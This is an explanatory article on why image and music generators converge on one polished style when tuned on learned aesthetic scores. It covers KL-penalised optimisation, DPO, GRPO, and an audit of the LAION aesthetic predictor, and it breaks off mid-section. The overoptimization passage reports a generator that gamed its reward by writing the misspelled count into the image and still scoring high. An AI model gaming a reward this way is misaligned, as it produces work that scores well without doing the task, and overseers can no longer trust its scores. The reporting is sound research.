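# Why image and music generators converge on one polished style when trained on learned aesthetic scores

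## How generators are trained on ratings of beauty

Image and music generators are models that make a picture or a recording from a short written description, called a prompt. Developers usually train them in two stages. The generator first learns to imitate a very large collection of existing pictures or music. Developers then train it further so that people will like what it makes. This second stage, called preference tuning, aims for outputs that win more human comparisons or get higher scores from an aesthetic reward model. An aesthetic reward model is a second model that has learned from human ratings or choices to give any image or piece of music a single score for how much people would like it. Developers use one because asking people about every output would take far too long.

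Preference tuning raises the scores, but it often makes the outputs similar. Many tuned generators have a recognizable default style that appears when the prompt doesn't specify a style, and sometimes even when it specifies a different one.

In *Flow-GRPO*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) tuned an image generator, Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, on PickScore, an aesthetic reward model that learned from people's choices between images. Before tuning, a model like this gives a visibly different picture each time a user runs a prompt such as "a woman on top of a horse", one of several the researchers used to track the effects of tuning. After tuning, the outputs converged on a single style, and repeated runs gave nearly the same picture. The average PickScore on test prompts rose from 21.72 to 23.41. In a second run, the researchers restrained the tuning with a KL penalty, explained below. The outputs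 stayed varied and the score still reached 23.31, so almost all of the gain was possible without the loss of variety.

### From noise to a picture

Most image generators are diffusion models. In training, a program adds random noise to real pictures and a neural network learns to remove it. To make a new picture, the network starts from pure noise and removes a little at a time, guided by the prompt. *Training Diffusion Models with Reinforcement Learning* (Black, Janner and colleagues, 2023) used 50 such steps. The starting noise comes from a random number called the seed, and a different seed gives a different picture for the same prompt. Flow matching models, a newer family that includes Stable Diffusion 3.5, calculate the steps differently but also turn noise into a picture.

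Some music generators do the same thing with a compressed form of sound. Others work like language models. An encoder turns recordings into sequences of numerical codes, each representing a fraction of a second, and the model generates a new sequence one code at a time, choosing each at random according to probabilities it computes.

For a given prompt $x$, the generator defines a probability distribution $\pi(y \mid x)$ over possible outputs $y$. Preference tuning moves probability from some outputs to others.

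### Turning taste into a number

The more direct way to build an aesthetic reward model is to show people one image at a time and ask for a rating, say from 1 to 10. The model $r$ then learns to predict the rating $s_i$ of each image $y_i$ by making the total squared error as small as possible:

$$\sum_i \big(r(y_i) - s_i\big)^2$$

The LAION aesthetic score, covered in the next section, comes from ratings of this kind. When raters disagree about a picture, the prediction that minimizes squared error is their mean rating, so a picture that half of them rate 10 and half rate 2 gets the same score as one that everybody rates 6.

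The other way is to show two images for the same prompt and ask which is better. This avoids the trouble that one person's 6 is another person's 8. To turn choices into scores, developers mostly use the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, give it in this form:

$$P(y_1 \text{ beats } y_2) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

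Training adjusts the scores to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. For a preferred output $y_w$ and a rejected one $y_l$, it minimizes $-\log \sigma(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l))$, averaged over all pairs. Only differences between scores matter, so adding 100 to every score for a prompt changes no prediction. Equal scores predict an even split, a gap of 0.5 predicts that the higher-scored output wins about 62% of the time, and a gap of 1 predicts about 73%.

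The formula uses the same $r$ no matter who is choosing, so it describes average taste, the single ranking that comes from pooling many people's choices. A later section explains how pooling changes the target.

### Training on the score

An aesthetic reward model is usually a neural network, so calculus gives the effect of a tiny change in each pixel on the score. In *Directly Fine-Tuning Diffusion Models on Differentiable Rewards*, Clark, Vicol and colleagues (2023) carried this calculation back through the picture and the denoising steps to the generator's parameters, then adjusted those parameters to raise the score. Going back through only the last denoising step raised the score most for a given amount of computing time. With the names of 45 common animals as prompts, the method raised the LAION score more than 200 times faster than the reinforcement learning of Black and colleagues.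 The pictures improved at first, then collapsed into very similar, high-scoring ones.

Reinforcement learning needs only the score, not its gradients. Black and colleagues treated each denoising step as a decision and made the decisions that led to high-scoring pictures more probable. When they used the LAION score as the reward and the same 45 animal names as prompts, the generator shifted from naturalistic images to artistic drawings, although the prompts did not ask for drawings.

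GRPO, short for group relative policy optimization, is the version that Liu and colleagues brought to flow matching models. For each prompt the generator makes a group of $G$ pictures (24 in their experiments), the reward model scores them, and each picture gets an "advantage":

$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \text{mean}(R_1, \dots, R_G)}{\text{std}(R_1, \dots, R_G)}$$

Training then makes the pictures that score above their group's average more probable and those that score below it less probable. If 24 pictures are almost equally good and their scores differ by a hundredth of a point, dividing by the standard deviation makes those differences as large as if the scores had been a full point apart. Training then strongly steers the generator towards a difference that viewers might barely notice, or that might be noise in the score.

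### The penalty and its optimum

If the score were all that counted, the ideal generator would make the single top-scoring output for each prompt, every time. Many methods therefore add a restraint. Developers keep a copy of the generator as it was before preference tuning, the reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, and the training objective charges for moving away from it:

$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}), \qquad \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) = \sum_y \pi(y \mid x) \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

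The KL divergence is zero when the two distributions are identical and grows as they become more different. The weight $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. *Flow-DPPO* (2026) still gives this objective for flow matching image models, with the penalty summed over the denoising steps. Rafailov and colleagues give two reasons for the penalty. It keeps the generator in the region where the reward model is accurate, and it stops the generator from collapsing onto single high-reward answers.

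The second of those is a hope that a little algebra can check. Fix one prompt and drop $x$ from the notation. Since $r(y) = \beta \log e^{r(y)/\beta}$, the reward can go inside the logarithm:

$$J(\pi) = -\beta \sum_y \pi(y) \log \frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\, e^{r(y)/\beta}}$$

Now let $Z = \sum_y \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\, e^{r(y)/\beta}$, and define a new distribution

$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{1}{Z}\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\, e^{r(y)/\beta}$$

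Substituting gives $J(\pi) = \beta \log Z - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*)$. The first term does not depend on $\pi$, and a KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions match. So the best possible tuned model is $\pi^*$: take each output's old probability, multiply it by $e^{r/\beta}$, and rescale so that everything adds up to one. Only the ratio $r/\beta$ matters, so a value of $\beta$ means little until one knows the scale of the score. (Liu and colleagues used 0.01 with PickScore, which says nothing by itself about whether their penalty was weak or strong.)

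This formula is also where DPO, direct preference optimization, comes from. Rafailov and colleagues solved it for the reward, which gives $r(y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)} + \beta \log Z$, and put the result into the Bradley-Terry model. $Z$ is the same for both outputs of a pair, so it cancels, and what remains is a loss on the generator itself:

$$-\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi(y_w)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y_l)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l)}\right)$$

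The generator learns directly from pairs of preferred and rejected outputs, without a separate reward model or reinforcement learning. *Direct Diffusion Score Preference Optimization via Stepwise Contrastive Policy-Pair Supervision* (2025) applies a related method to two versions of Stable Diffusion, using Pick-a-Pic, a collection of people's choices between generated images. One of its two measures of success is PickScore, which was trained on the same collection. A higher PickScore is therefore good evidence that the tuning had its intended effect, but weaker evidence that people outside that pool of raters would prefer the images.

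### Three styles and a faultless score

Suppose the reference model makes a glossy picture 20% of the time for one prompt, a plain one 50% and a rough one 30%, and the rewards are 1, 0.5 and 0. At $\beta = 1$, the glossy picture's weight is $0.2 \times e^{1} \approx 0.544$, the plain one's is $0.5 \times e^{0.5} \approx 0.824$, and the rough one's stays at 0.3. These sum to 1.668, so the glossy share rises to $0.544 / 1.668$, or about 33%. At $\beta = 0.1$, the three multipliers are $e^{10} \approx 22{,}026$, $e^{5} \approx 148$ and 1.

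| | Glossy | Plain | Rough |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 20% | 50% | 30% |
| Tuned, β = 1 | 33% | 49% | 18% |
| Tuned, β = 0.5 | 47% | 43% | 10% |
| Tuned, β = 0.2 | 82% | 17% | 0.8% |
| Tuned, β = 0.1 | 98% | 1.7% | 0.007% |

Tuning can make a generator collapse onto one style even when the reward has no errors. Suppose this reward is a perfect Bradley-Terry score, fitted to an unlimited number of honest choices. A gap of 0.5 then means that people prefer the glossy picture to the plain one in 62% of comparisons, which is a fairly mild preference. Yet the model tuned at $\beta = 0.1$ makes 59 glossy pictures for each plain one. Tuning multiplies the old ratio of glossy to plain by the odds of preferring glossy, about 1.65 to 1, raised to the power $1/\beta$. Here that is the tenth power, or about 148.

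The penalty does not prevent this because it is small even for total collapse. A generator that made only glossy pictures would have a KL divergence of $\log(1/0.2) \approx 1.61$ from the reference model, which at $\beta = 0.1$ gives a penalty of 0.16, while the average reward would rise from 0.45 to 1. Huang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *ARMOR*, describe the underlying asymmetry: the usual KL penalty penalizes a model for producing outputs that were unlikely under the reference model, but not for dropping outputs that the reference model used to make. Their evidence comes from language models that solve mathematics problems. Raising $\beta$ sharply reduced the reverse KL, which is the divergence that the penalty measures. The forward KL, which swaps the two models in the formula and is sensitive to lost outputs, fell much more slowly.

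*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) derives the same optimum for a finite set of options and concludes that the generator cannot collapse, because every option the reference model could produce keeps a probability above zero. The rough style in the table does keep a probability above zero, but it amounts to only one picture in about 15,000. *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues, 2025) draws the opposite conclusion from the same algebra. It argues that at the low values of $\beta$ in common use, the optimum is itself a narrow distribution, so an algorithm that collapses is optimizing the objective correctly. This second conclusion is the useful one for a user who would like to see a rough picture now and then.

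The formula is no kinder to styles that are rare and well liked. For any two outputs $a$ and $b$,

$$\frac{\pi^*(a)}{\pi^*(b)} = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(b)}\, e^{(r(a) - r(b))/\beta}$$

When two styles earn equal rewards, the exponential is 1 for any $\beta$, so tuning doesn't change the ratio between them. Suppose 1% of the pictures are etchings (taken from the rough share) and people like them exactly as much as the glossy ones. There are 20 glossy pictures for each etching both before and after tuning. At $\beta = 0.1$ the etchings rise to about 5% of the total because the plain and rough styles have nearly disappeared. To become as common as the glossy pictures, they would need a reward higher by $\beta \log 20$, about 0.3. GX-Chen and colleagues base a remedy on this calculation, adding enough reward to good but rare outputs to offset their initial rarity. They tested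 it on language models and on models that design molecules, so whether it would work on image generators is an open question.

Training can also narrow the outputs further than the optimum requires. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (Nicolicioiu, Pezeshki and Courville, 2026) notes that the optimum preserves the ratio between equally rewarded outputs, but methods such as GRPO still tend to concentrate on a smaller set of them during training. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (Sinha, Elango and Liu, 2026) describes a mechanism for the case where training maximizes expected reward alone. In its simplified model, the push that an outcome receives equals its advantage multiplied by its current probability. A style that makes up 20% of the pictures thus gets twenty times the push of an equally good style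 at 1%, because the generator samples it twenty times as often. As the common style's lead grows, the generator samples it more often, which widens the lead further.

### Overoptimization and mode collapse

Clark and colleagues took the sameness of their animal pictures as a sign of deficiencies in the score. The score may have had some, but their objective was expected reward with no KL term, and a generator maximizes that by producing the top-scoring output every time, however good the score is. We therefore cannot tell from sameness alone whether the score was wrong, so it helps to distinguish a flawed score from an objective that favors sameness.

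Overoptimization is training on an imperfect score past the point where a higher score still means a better result. For example, Black and colleagues trained a generator on prompts that asked for a certain number of animals, with a vision-language model as the judge. The generator learned to write the number into the picture. One image had the words "sixx ttutttas" above eight turtles, and it scored high even though the mistake is obvious at a glance.

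Mode collapse is a loss of variety, in which a generator produces only a few of the kinds of output it could produce before. Automatic quality measures can miss it because each picture may be good, and the failure appears only when many are compared. In the experiment of Liu and colleagues, the untuned model had an average LAION aesthetic score of 5.39, the tuned model that kept its variety had 5.92, and the collapsed one had 6.15. They suggest that quality held up in the collapsed model because PickScore overlaps with the measures they used to check it. That seems right, but another, simpler reason is that a score computed on one picture at a time does not measure whether the next picture is the same.

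Overoptimization was first measured carefully on language models. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) used a large "gold" reward model to stand in for human raters, trained smaller proxy models on its choices, and then optimized against the proxies. The gold score rose and then fell, while the proxy score kept rising. In their setup, the KL penalty helped the gold score no more than stopping early would have, though they warned that this might depend on their settings. Liu and colleagues got a different result for images. With enough extra training, the penalized run nearly matched the unpenalized run's score while keeping its own image quality and variety.

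*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the curve from 2022 also fits DPO and its relatives, so overoptimization occurs even without a separate reward model. *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) repeated the gold-and-proxy design with a much larger gold model and examined how the amount of data limits useful tuning. It found that the achievable gain in true reward grows roughly as $\sqrt{\min\{\log M, K\}}$, where $M$ is the number of comparisons and $K$ is the permitted KL divergence. Once $K$ exceeds about $\log M$, moving further from the reference model risks fitting the proxy's errors. More data raises this limit slowly, since going from a thousand comparisons to a million doubles $\log M$ and raises the attainable gain by about 41%.

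### Two kinds of diversity

A generator can lose two kinds of variety. Same-prompt diversity is how much its outputs differ when a user runs one prompt many times. Style coverage is how many different styles it can produce when prompts ask for them. The near-identical pictures from different seeds in the *Flow-GRPO* experiment are a loss of same-prompt diversity. Chen, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Taming Preference Mode Collapse via Directional Decoupling Alignment in Diffusion Reinforcement Learning*, built a test that partly measures style coverage. Each of its 3,200 prompts names an explicit attribute, with 800 prompts each for subject identity, artistic style, layout and tonal qualities. They point out that some earlier tests instead measured how much outputs vary on ambiguous prompts.

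A generator can have style coverage without same-prompt diversity, or the reverse. If it makes the same oil painting every time someone asks for an oil painting of a dog, and the same pencil sketch every time someone asks for a sketch, it has style coverage but no same-prompt diversity. A user who writes detailed prompts might hardly mind. If it varies the breed, pose and background but renders everything with the same gloss, it has same-prompt diversity but no style coverage, and a user who wants a sketch can't get one.

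The two losses also differ in whether they require a flawed score. A faultless score was enough to ruin same-prompt diversity in the three-style example, but an explicit request is overridden only when the score gives too little weight to the prompt. Suppose the prompt asks for a rough sketch, and the reference model's outputs are 95% rough, 4% plain and 1% glossy. A reward model that took the request into account would score rough highest, but suppose the rewards stay at 1 for glossy, 0.5 for plain and 0 for rough. At $\beta = 1$, the rough style still makes up 91% of the outputs. At $\beta = 0.1$, the glossy style makes up 97%, and fewer than one in 200 outputs is the rough sketch the user asked for. The LAION aesthetic score, which Black and colleagues and Clark and colleagues both used as a reward, depends only on the image, so it cannot take the prompt into account.

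## The LAION aesthetic score and whose taste it records

The LAION aesthetic score comes from the LAION-Aesthetics Predictor, which began as a way to filter images. LAION is a non-profit that Christoph Schuhmann, a German high school teacher, founded in 2021 to publish open datasets. Its LAION-5B dataset lists 5.86 billion captioned images from the web, too many to sort by hand. *LAION-Aesthetics* (Schuhmann, 2022) describes small models that sort images by predicting how people would answer "How much do you like this image on a scale from 1 to 10?"

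### A linear score

The predictor works on embeddings from CLIP, an OpenAI model that turns pictures and texts into lists of numbers, so that a picture and a fitting caption are close together. RiversHaveWings (2021), a developer of AI art tools who posts under that name, had already used CLIP embeddings this way in December 2021, fitting a linear regression from them to the average ratings of contest photographs. The regression gave a direction in the embedding space along which generated pictures became more "aesthetic".

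Schuhmann's first version used 5,000 rated images. For the second, which became the standard one, he trained several networks on three larger datasets. The networks with nonlinear steps predicted the ratings slightly better, but he chose a linear one because, in his subjective view, it picked the most appealing images out of LAION-5B. IQA-PyTorch, a package of image-quality measures, includes a copy of the predictor. Its *Source code for pyiqa.archs.laion_aes_arch* shows a network of five layers with the nonlinear functions between them commented out.

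Five linear layers in a row do the same work as one. For an embedding $e$, which the program first scales to length 1, the score is

$$s(e) = w \cdot e + b = \|w\| \cos\theta + b$$

where $\theta$ is the angle between the embedding and a fixed direction $w$. The score is therefore highest at a single point, where the embedding lines up with $w$. CLIP itself is nonlinear, so the score can still respond to complicated features of a picture. But the last step cannot make a feature count in favour of one kind of picture and against another unless CLIP has already encoded the combination. A generator that trains on this score gets a push in the same direction whether the prompt is "cat" or "shark".

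### The raters

In *The Algorithmic Gaze of Image Quality Assessment*, Taylor, Agnew and colleagues (2026) used public sources to reconstruct how Schuhmann made the predictor: code, data repositories, the announcement and a ten-minute explanatory video that they found through an old message on LAION's chat server. Their counts for the three datasets are as follows.

| | AVA | Simulacra Aesthetic Captions | LAION-Logos |
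|---|---|---|---|
| Images | 255,530 | 146,372 | 26,730 |
| Content | Contest photographs | AI-generated images | Web images, collected for the text in them |
| Raters | Members of a photography site | 294 AI enthusiasts | 18 volunteers |
| Average ratings per image | 210.1 | 1.2 | 1.48 |

(Schuhmann's announcement gives 176,000 for Simulacra, which is the number of ratings, and 15,000 for LAION-Logos, which does not match the later count.)

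AVA (Aesthetic Visual Analysis) comes from DPChallenge, an English-language site where members enter photographs in themed contests and rate them from 1 to 10. The Simulacra images come from a bot on the chat service Discord. Its developer, JD-P, says in *Simulacra Aesthetic Captions Bot* that it collects feedback for training models that guide generated images towards human preferences. Volunteers typed prompts and rated the results. The 50 most active volunteers supplied 87.4% of the ratings, roughly 3,000 each. The dataset's documentation warns that the participants were mostly Western developers and enthusiasts of open-source AI, and that their taste would lean towards "STEM, fantasy, nerdy, esoteric".

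In the video, Schuhmann explains that he included each dataset once because that worked best by his own taste. This choice had a large effect on whose opinions counted. The photographers cast about 99.6% of the votes, but a photograph with 210 votes and a generated picture with one vote each count as one training example. So the enthusiasts and volunteers supplied 40% of the examples with the remaining 0.4% of the votes.

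They probably also supplied most of the extreme ratings. An average of 210 votes rarely comes near 10, and only 0.23% of AVA's photographs, fewer than 600, average below 2 or above 8. A picture rated by only one person gets a 10 whenever that person loves it. A fit that minimizes squared error responds to large differences in the ratings, and many of the largest were between one enthusiast's favourite fantasy picture and another's failed one. That would help explain why the predictor gives high scores to pictures that look painted, even though 60% of its training images are photographs.

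Schuhmann chose by eye among networks that predicted the ratings almost equally well, so the raters determined most of the score and he determined the rest. Taylor and colleagues therefore go a little too far when they conclude that the design reflects the taste of one man. Still, nobody checked his choice against other people's judgments, and he described the work as unfinished and asked for volunteers to improve it. As of January 2026, LAION had not released a successor.

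### What the average leaves out

*AVA* (Murray, Marchesotti and Perronnin, 2012) gives the full distribution of votes for each photograph because an average does not show how far people agreed. It also compares photographs with similar averages but different variances. Low-variance photographs tended to have conventional subjects and techniques, while high-variance ones were more often edgy or open to interpretation. One entry in a contest called "Faceless" had an average of 5.46 and a variance of 5.27. The comments suggest that many voters found it funny and others may have found it rude. The comparison was qualitative and based on examples, so it supports a tendency but does not measure its strength.

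Murray and colleagues also found that a bell curve fits most of the vote distributions adequately, so a photograph's mean and variance give a rough estimate of how many voters scored it highly. At a mean of 5.46, about 19% of voters would give a photograph 8 or more if the variance were 5.27, compared with about 7% if it were 2. The higher-variance photograph would also have more than twice as many people who dislike it. A predictor that learns only the mean has the same target for both photographs, so a generator tuned on its score gets no extra reward for making a picture that a fifth of viewers would love.

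The median image in each of the other two datasets has just one rating, so there was hardly any disagreement to lose. When an image has a single rating, its score is one person's opinion, but training treats it as everyone's.

The average also drops the context of a vote. DPChallenge members judged how well a photograph met a theme, and average scores varied by theme. Contests called "Despair", "Fear" and "Pain" were among the lowest, at about 4.8. Murray and colleagues suggest that gloomy or subdued themes lower the votes. Abstract titles may also be hard to photograph well, since "Obsolete" and "Waiting" scored badly too. The predictor receives the low score without the theme, so a frightening photograph that suited "Fear" counts as a slightly worse picture.

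### An audit with museum pictures

To find out which images the finished predictor scores highly, Taylor and colleagues ran it on art collections and analysed the captions of images it had already scored. They mostly compared images scoring above and below 6.5, a threshold researchers commonly use to pick out high-quality images.

For the captions, they took the 1.2 billion LAION images with scores of at least 4.5 and looked for words that were unusually common among the roughly 625,000 with scores of 6.5 or more. Their measure was pointwise mutual information:

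$$\mathrm{PMI} = \log \frac{P(\text{word in caption} \mid \text{score} \geq 6.5)}{P(\text{word in caption})}$$

The measure is zero when a word is as common above the threshold as in the whole set, positive when it is more common and negative when it is rarer. Of the identity terms tested, "woman" and "women" had the highest value, appearing in 15,706 of the high-scoring captions. Words for men and for gay, lesbian and transgender people had negative values. "Gay" appeared in 102 of the high-scoring captions, "lesbian" in 20 and "transgender" in 9. Captions that mentioned Hindus, Buddhists or Christians were over-represented, and those that mentioned Jews or Muslims were under-represented.

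These associations describe the filtered dataset well, but they are weaker evidence about what the predictor responds to. Captions containing "woman" may often belong to professional portraits, and the lighting could account for the score. Some search terms also match captions that don't describe people. The pattern for "white" had a PMI of −0.95, the same as the pattern for "Latino" and its variants, but it also matches white walls and white shoes.

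The museum data avoid the problem with captions because curators recorded what each object is. Of 249,351 images from the Metropolitan Museum of Art in New York, 177 scored at least 6.5. They included 72 oil paintings, 60 Japanese woodblock prints, 26 watercolours and 15 photographs. Two Japanese printmakers, Hokusai and Hiroshige, made 55 of the 177.

| Department | Images | Median score | Images at 6.5 or above |
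|---|---|---|---|
| European Paintings | 2,289 | 5.73 | 35 |
| Photographs | 6,685 | 5.40 | 15 |
| Asian Art | 30,597 | 4.93 | 60 |
| The American Wing | 12,292 | 4.86 | 49 |
| European Sculpture and Decorative Arts | 37,709 | 4.72 | 1 |
| Africa, the Ancient Americas and Oceania | 6,191 | 4.71 | 0 |
| Islamic Art | 13,054 | 4.56 | 0 |
| Greek and Roman Art | 30,011 | 4.29 | 0 |

Taylor and colleagues read this as a preference for Western and Japanese art over the art of most of the world, though they add that a preference for flat, figurative pictures may explain part of it. Their figures suggest that it explains a good deal. European sculpture and decorative art has almost the same median as the art of Africa, the ancient Americas and Oceania, and Greek and Roman art, the foundation of the Western canon, comes last. Catalogue photographs of objects such as vases score low wherever the objects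 were made. The department totals don't separate culture from medium, which would require comparing paintings with paintings, such as Persian miniatures with European ones of the same size. Under either explanation, filtering a dataset by score removes most of the images from cultures whose museum collections consist mainly of objects.

The other collection, WikiArt, has 81,444 works, mostly by Western artists of the mid-1800s to the mid-1900s. Their scores vary widely by painter. Of 214 works by Edouard Cortès, a French painter of city streets, 208 reached 6.5, and so did 168 of 170 by Antoine Blanchard, who painted similar scenes. Only one of Pablo Picasso's 762 works reached that score, and none of Salvador Dalí's 479 or Andy Warhol's 107 did. None of the 4,968 abstract paintings reached even 6.

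Cityscapes did best of all the genres, with 539 of 4,602 scoring 6.5 or above. But Cortès and Blanchard together have 376 works at that level. If WikiArt files all their paintings as cityscapes, the remaining painters' share is about 4%, the same as for landscapes. The high scores for cityscapes may therefore mostly reflect how these two men painted Paris. The genre figures also fit poorly with the audit's claim that the predictor reproduces a male gaze, since only 3 of 1,923 nude paintings reached 6.5.

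Taylor and colleagues suggest that the score would be better called a measure of photorealism, but the evidence better fits a taste for recognizable, picturesque scenes. The score does put realist painting far above cubism and abstraction. However, the Met's photographs have a lower median than its European paintings, and Hokusai's prints, with their flat colours and drawn outlines, don't look like photographs. *ERNIE-Image Technical Report* (2026), which describes a recent image generator, compared several predictors on a small set of pictures and found that LAION's gave disproportionately high scores to anime and casual snapshots.

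### Forty-five animals

In 2023 two research groups used the LAION aesthetic filter's score as a training target. Both fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 1.4 using the names of 45 common animals as prompts, such as "cat" and "kangaroo". These prompts don't specify pose, setting, light or medium, so any style the pictures came to share resulted from the training.

Black and colleagues called their reinforcement learning method DDPO, for denoising diffusion policy optimization. The shift from naturalistic animals to artistic drawings extended beyond the 45 animals used in this training. The average score also rose for 38 other animals and, to a lesser degree, for 50 everyday objects such as toasters and coffee cups, because the generator had learned a style that it applied to new subjects too.

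Black and colleagues reported that the score for the prompt "wolf" rose from 5.95 to 6.63 after 20,000 evaluations of the reward, but they later told Clark and colleagues that their aesthetic reward had contained a bug. A corrected run reached 7.4 after 50,000 evaluations across the animal prompts.

The aesthetic score may also not be the only cause of the drawings. In a separate experiment, Black and colleagues rewarded the generator for matching prompts such as "a dolphin riding a bike", with no aesthetic score involved, and nearly all of the pictures still became more cartoon-like. They suggest that this may be because pictures of animals doing human things are usually cartoons, or because the model that judged the match may recognize simple drawings more easily. Neither explanation applies to the prompt "wolf" under the aesthetic score, but the result is a reason not to treat every drift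 towards illustration as evidence that the reward favors it.

Clark and colleagues ran a cleaner test as a baseline for their own method, DRaFT (direct reward fine-tuning). They left the generator unchanged and searched for the prompt wording that gave the highest LAION score. The highest-scoring prompt asked for a stunning, beautiful oil painting of the animal with cinematic lighting and golden hour light. Because the generator stayed the same, this shows fairly directly which of its existing styles the score ranks highest, at least among the wordings they tried.

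They also ran DRaFT on the same animal prompts with three rewards: the LAION score, PickScore and HPSv2, which is also trained on people's choices between images. The three tuned generators made quite different pictures from the same starting noise, and HPSv2 generally led to more colourful and less photorealistic ones. The particular look therefore depends on which score the developer chose.

### Attempts to keep the variety

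Black and colleagues used no KL penalty. They checked each model's saved versions by hand and chose the last one before the pictures deteriorated. Clark and colleagues tried several remedies and reported which ones failed.

The first attempted fix was dropout, which switches off a random part of the reward model at each step so that the generator can't rely on any one feature. The pictures still collapsed with 95% of the reward model switched off, probably because the score is linear. Random omissions change the push at each step, but over many steps they average out to the same direction $w$, so the generator ends up in much the same place.

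Next they added a reward for difference, calculated by pairing the pictures in each training batch and measuring the distance between the two, either pixel by pixel or with LPIPS, a network-based estimate of how different two images look to people. With a large weight on LPIPS, the pictures differed more, but their aesthetic scores fell and they became overly stylized. Part of the difficulty is that distance doesn't specify what should vary. Two cats in clashing, exaggerated colours are far apart, and so are an etching and a photograph, but a user is likely to want only the second kind of variety.

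The third group of remedies was meant to reduce overoptimization more than sameness. Clark and colleagues tested them with HPSv2 as the training reward and PickScore as the check, comparing early stopping, a KL penalty computed on the last denoising step, and scaling. DRaFT stores everything the generator has learned from the reward in a small set of added weights, called LoRA weights. Scaling multiplies these weights by a number below 1, which moves the generator part of the way back to its original state. Scaling worked best, and because it needs no retraining, a developer or user can adjust the strength of the style afterwards. But it weakens the effect of the tuning as it restores the old behaviour, and Clark and colleagues did not test whether it keeps more variety at a given LAION score.

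A larger run showed the second kind of loss, in style coverage. Clark and colleagues trained one generator on a weighted mixture of PickScore, HPSv2 and the LAION score, using a large set of prompts. It followed some prompts much better. It almost always drew "a raccoon washing dishes" correctly, while the original model did so less than half the time. But it also sometimes produced elaborate, detailed pictures when the prompt asked for a simple drawing. Two of the three scores take the prompt as input, but that was not enough to keep these pictures simple.

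Neither of the 2023 papers measured the loss of variety; the evidence is in their sample pictures. Later work measured it routinely. *Diffusion Alignment as Variational Expectation-Maximization* (2025) uses the average LPIPS distance between pictures as a measure of diversity, and reports it separately for pictures from the same prompt and for all pictures. Its comparison pictures from DDPO and DRaFT come from the last version of each model before significant collapse. By then, researchers expected these methods to collapse if training ran long enough.

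### From museum scores to generated pictures

The audit and the tuning experiments concern the same predictor, but the audit only partly predicts the experiments' results. The score favours Cortès over Picasso, and the experiments give some support to the idea that generators tuned on it will paint like Cortès, since golden light on an oil painting is close to his usual manner. However, the audit's description of the score as a measure of photorealism would suggest that Black and colleagues' animals should become more like photographs, when in fact they became drawings.

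One reason for the gap is that tuning compares pictures made for the same prompt. DDPO normalizes each score by the running average for its prompt, so training is unaffected if wolves as a group score higher than hedgehogs. The preferences between subjects that the audit found, such as landscapes over abstract art, have little influence when every candidate is a picture of a wolf. Differences in style among the wolf pictures do affect training, but the museum data reveal these only indirectly, because painters choose subject and style together.

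The final look also depends on the reference model, because tuning reweights what the generator already tends to make, as the formula for the optimum showed. Two generators tuned on the same score can therefore end up with different looks. A tuned generator can also leave the range that the audit covered. The median Cortès painting scores 7.09, and the corrected DDPO run reached 7.4 with pictures of animals. At that level the score is extrapolating beyond nearly all the art in the museum sample, so the sample can't show what pictures with such scores look like. Giving one generator the same subjects in many styles and ranking the styles by score would provide a more direct forecast. Clark and colleagues did roughly this in their search for the best wording.

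The audit bears more directly on the predictor's original job of filtering training data, because there a low score removes a picture from what the generator learns without any optimization in between. The effect still depends heavily on the threshold. The first version of Stable Diffusion trained on the LAION images with scores of 5 or more, about 600 million of the 2.37 billion with English captions. The median Picasso scores 5.51, the median Warhol 5.22 and the median Dalí 5.17, so more than half of each artist's WikiArt pictures would have passed. The median abstract painting, at 4.94, would have just missed, and so would the typical image from most of the Met's departments. The near-total exclusion of modern art applies to the subset of 625,000 images scoring 6.5 or more, which researchers often use for further tuning and evaluation.

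### Where the score is still in use

To tune image generators towards what people like, developers have largely moved to scores that use both the prompt and the picture and are trained on comparisons between generated images. *Direct Diffusion Score Preference Optimization via Stepwise Contrastive Policy-Pair Supervision*, for example, measures aesthetic quality with HPSv2 and PickScore, not the LAION score. Some companies build their own scores. After finding the existing predictors biased, the ERNIE-Image team further trained an 8-billion-parameter vision-language model on ratings by its own annotators.

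Researchers working on tuning methods still use the old LAION score, partly because it takes little compute, has usable gradients and allows comparison with earlier results. *Confronting Reward Overoptimization for Diffusion Models* (2024) reuses the same 45 animals. *Diffusion Alignment as Variational Expectation-Maximization* uses the LAION score as its main reward, and *Diffusion Fine-Tuning via Reparameterized Policy Gradient of the Soft Q-Function* (2025) uses it alongside HPSv2. The score's tendency to cause collapse is an advantage in these papers, since testing a method meant to prevent collapse requires a reward that reliably causes it. The score is harder to justify as a general measure of quality, since the collapsed generator in the *Flow-GRPO* experiment scored highest on it.

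## FLUX trained on a human preference score

The LAION score does not take the prompt as input, and a score that does might make a tuned generator follow requests better. In the best-measured test of this idea, Chen and colleagues used several methods to tune FLUX.1-dev, a flow matching image generator from Black Forest Labs, on a score called HPS-v2.1. The method that raised the score most left the generator with about a quarter of its original style coverage.

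### HPS-v2.1

HPS stands for Human Preference Score. It is a version of CLIP with further training on the Human Preference Dataset, which records people's choices between images made for the same prompt. The model turns the prompt $c$ and the picture $x$ into embeddings of length 1, and the score is the cosine of the angle between them:

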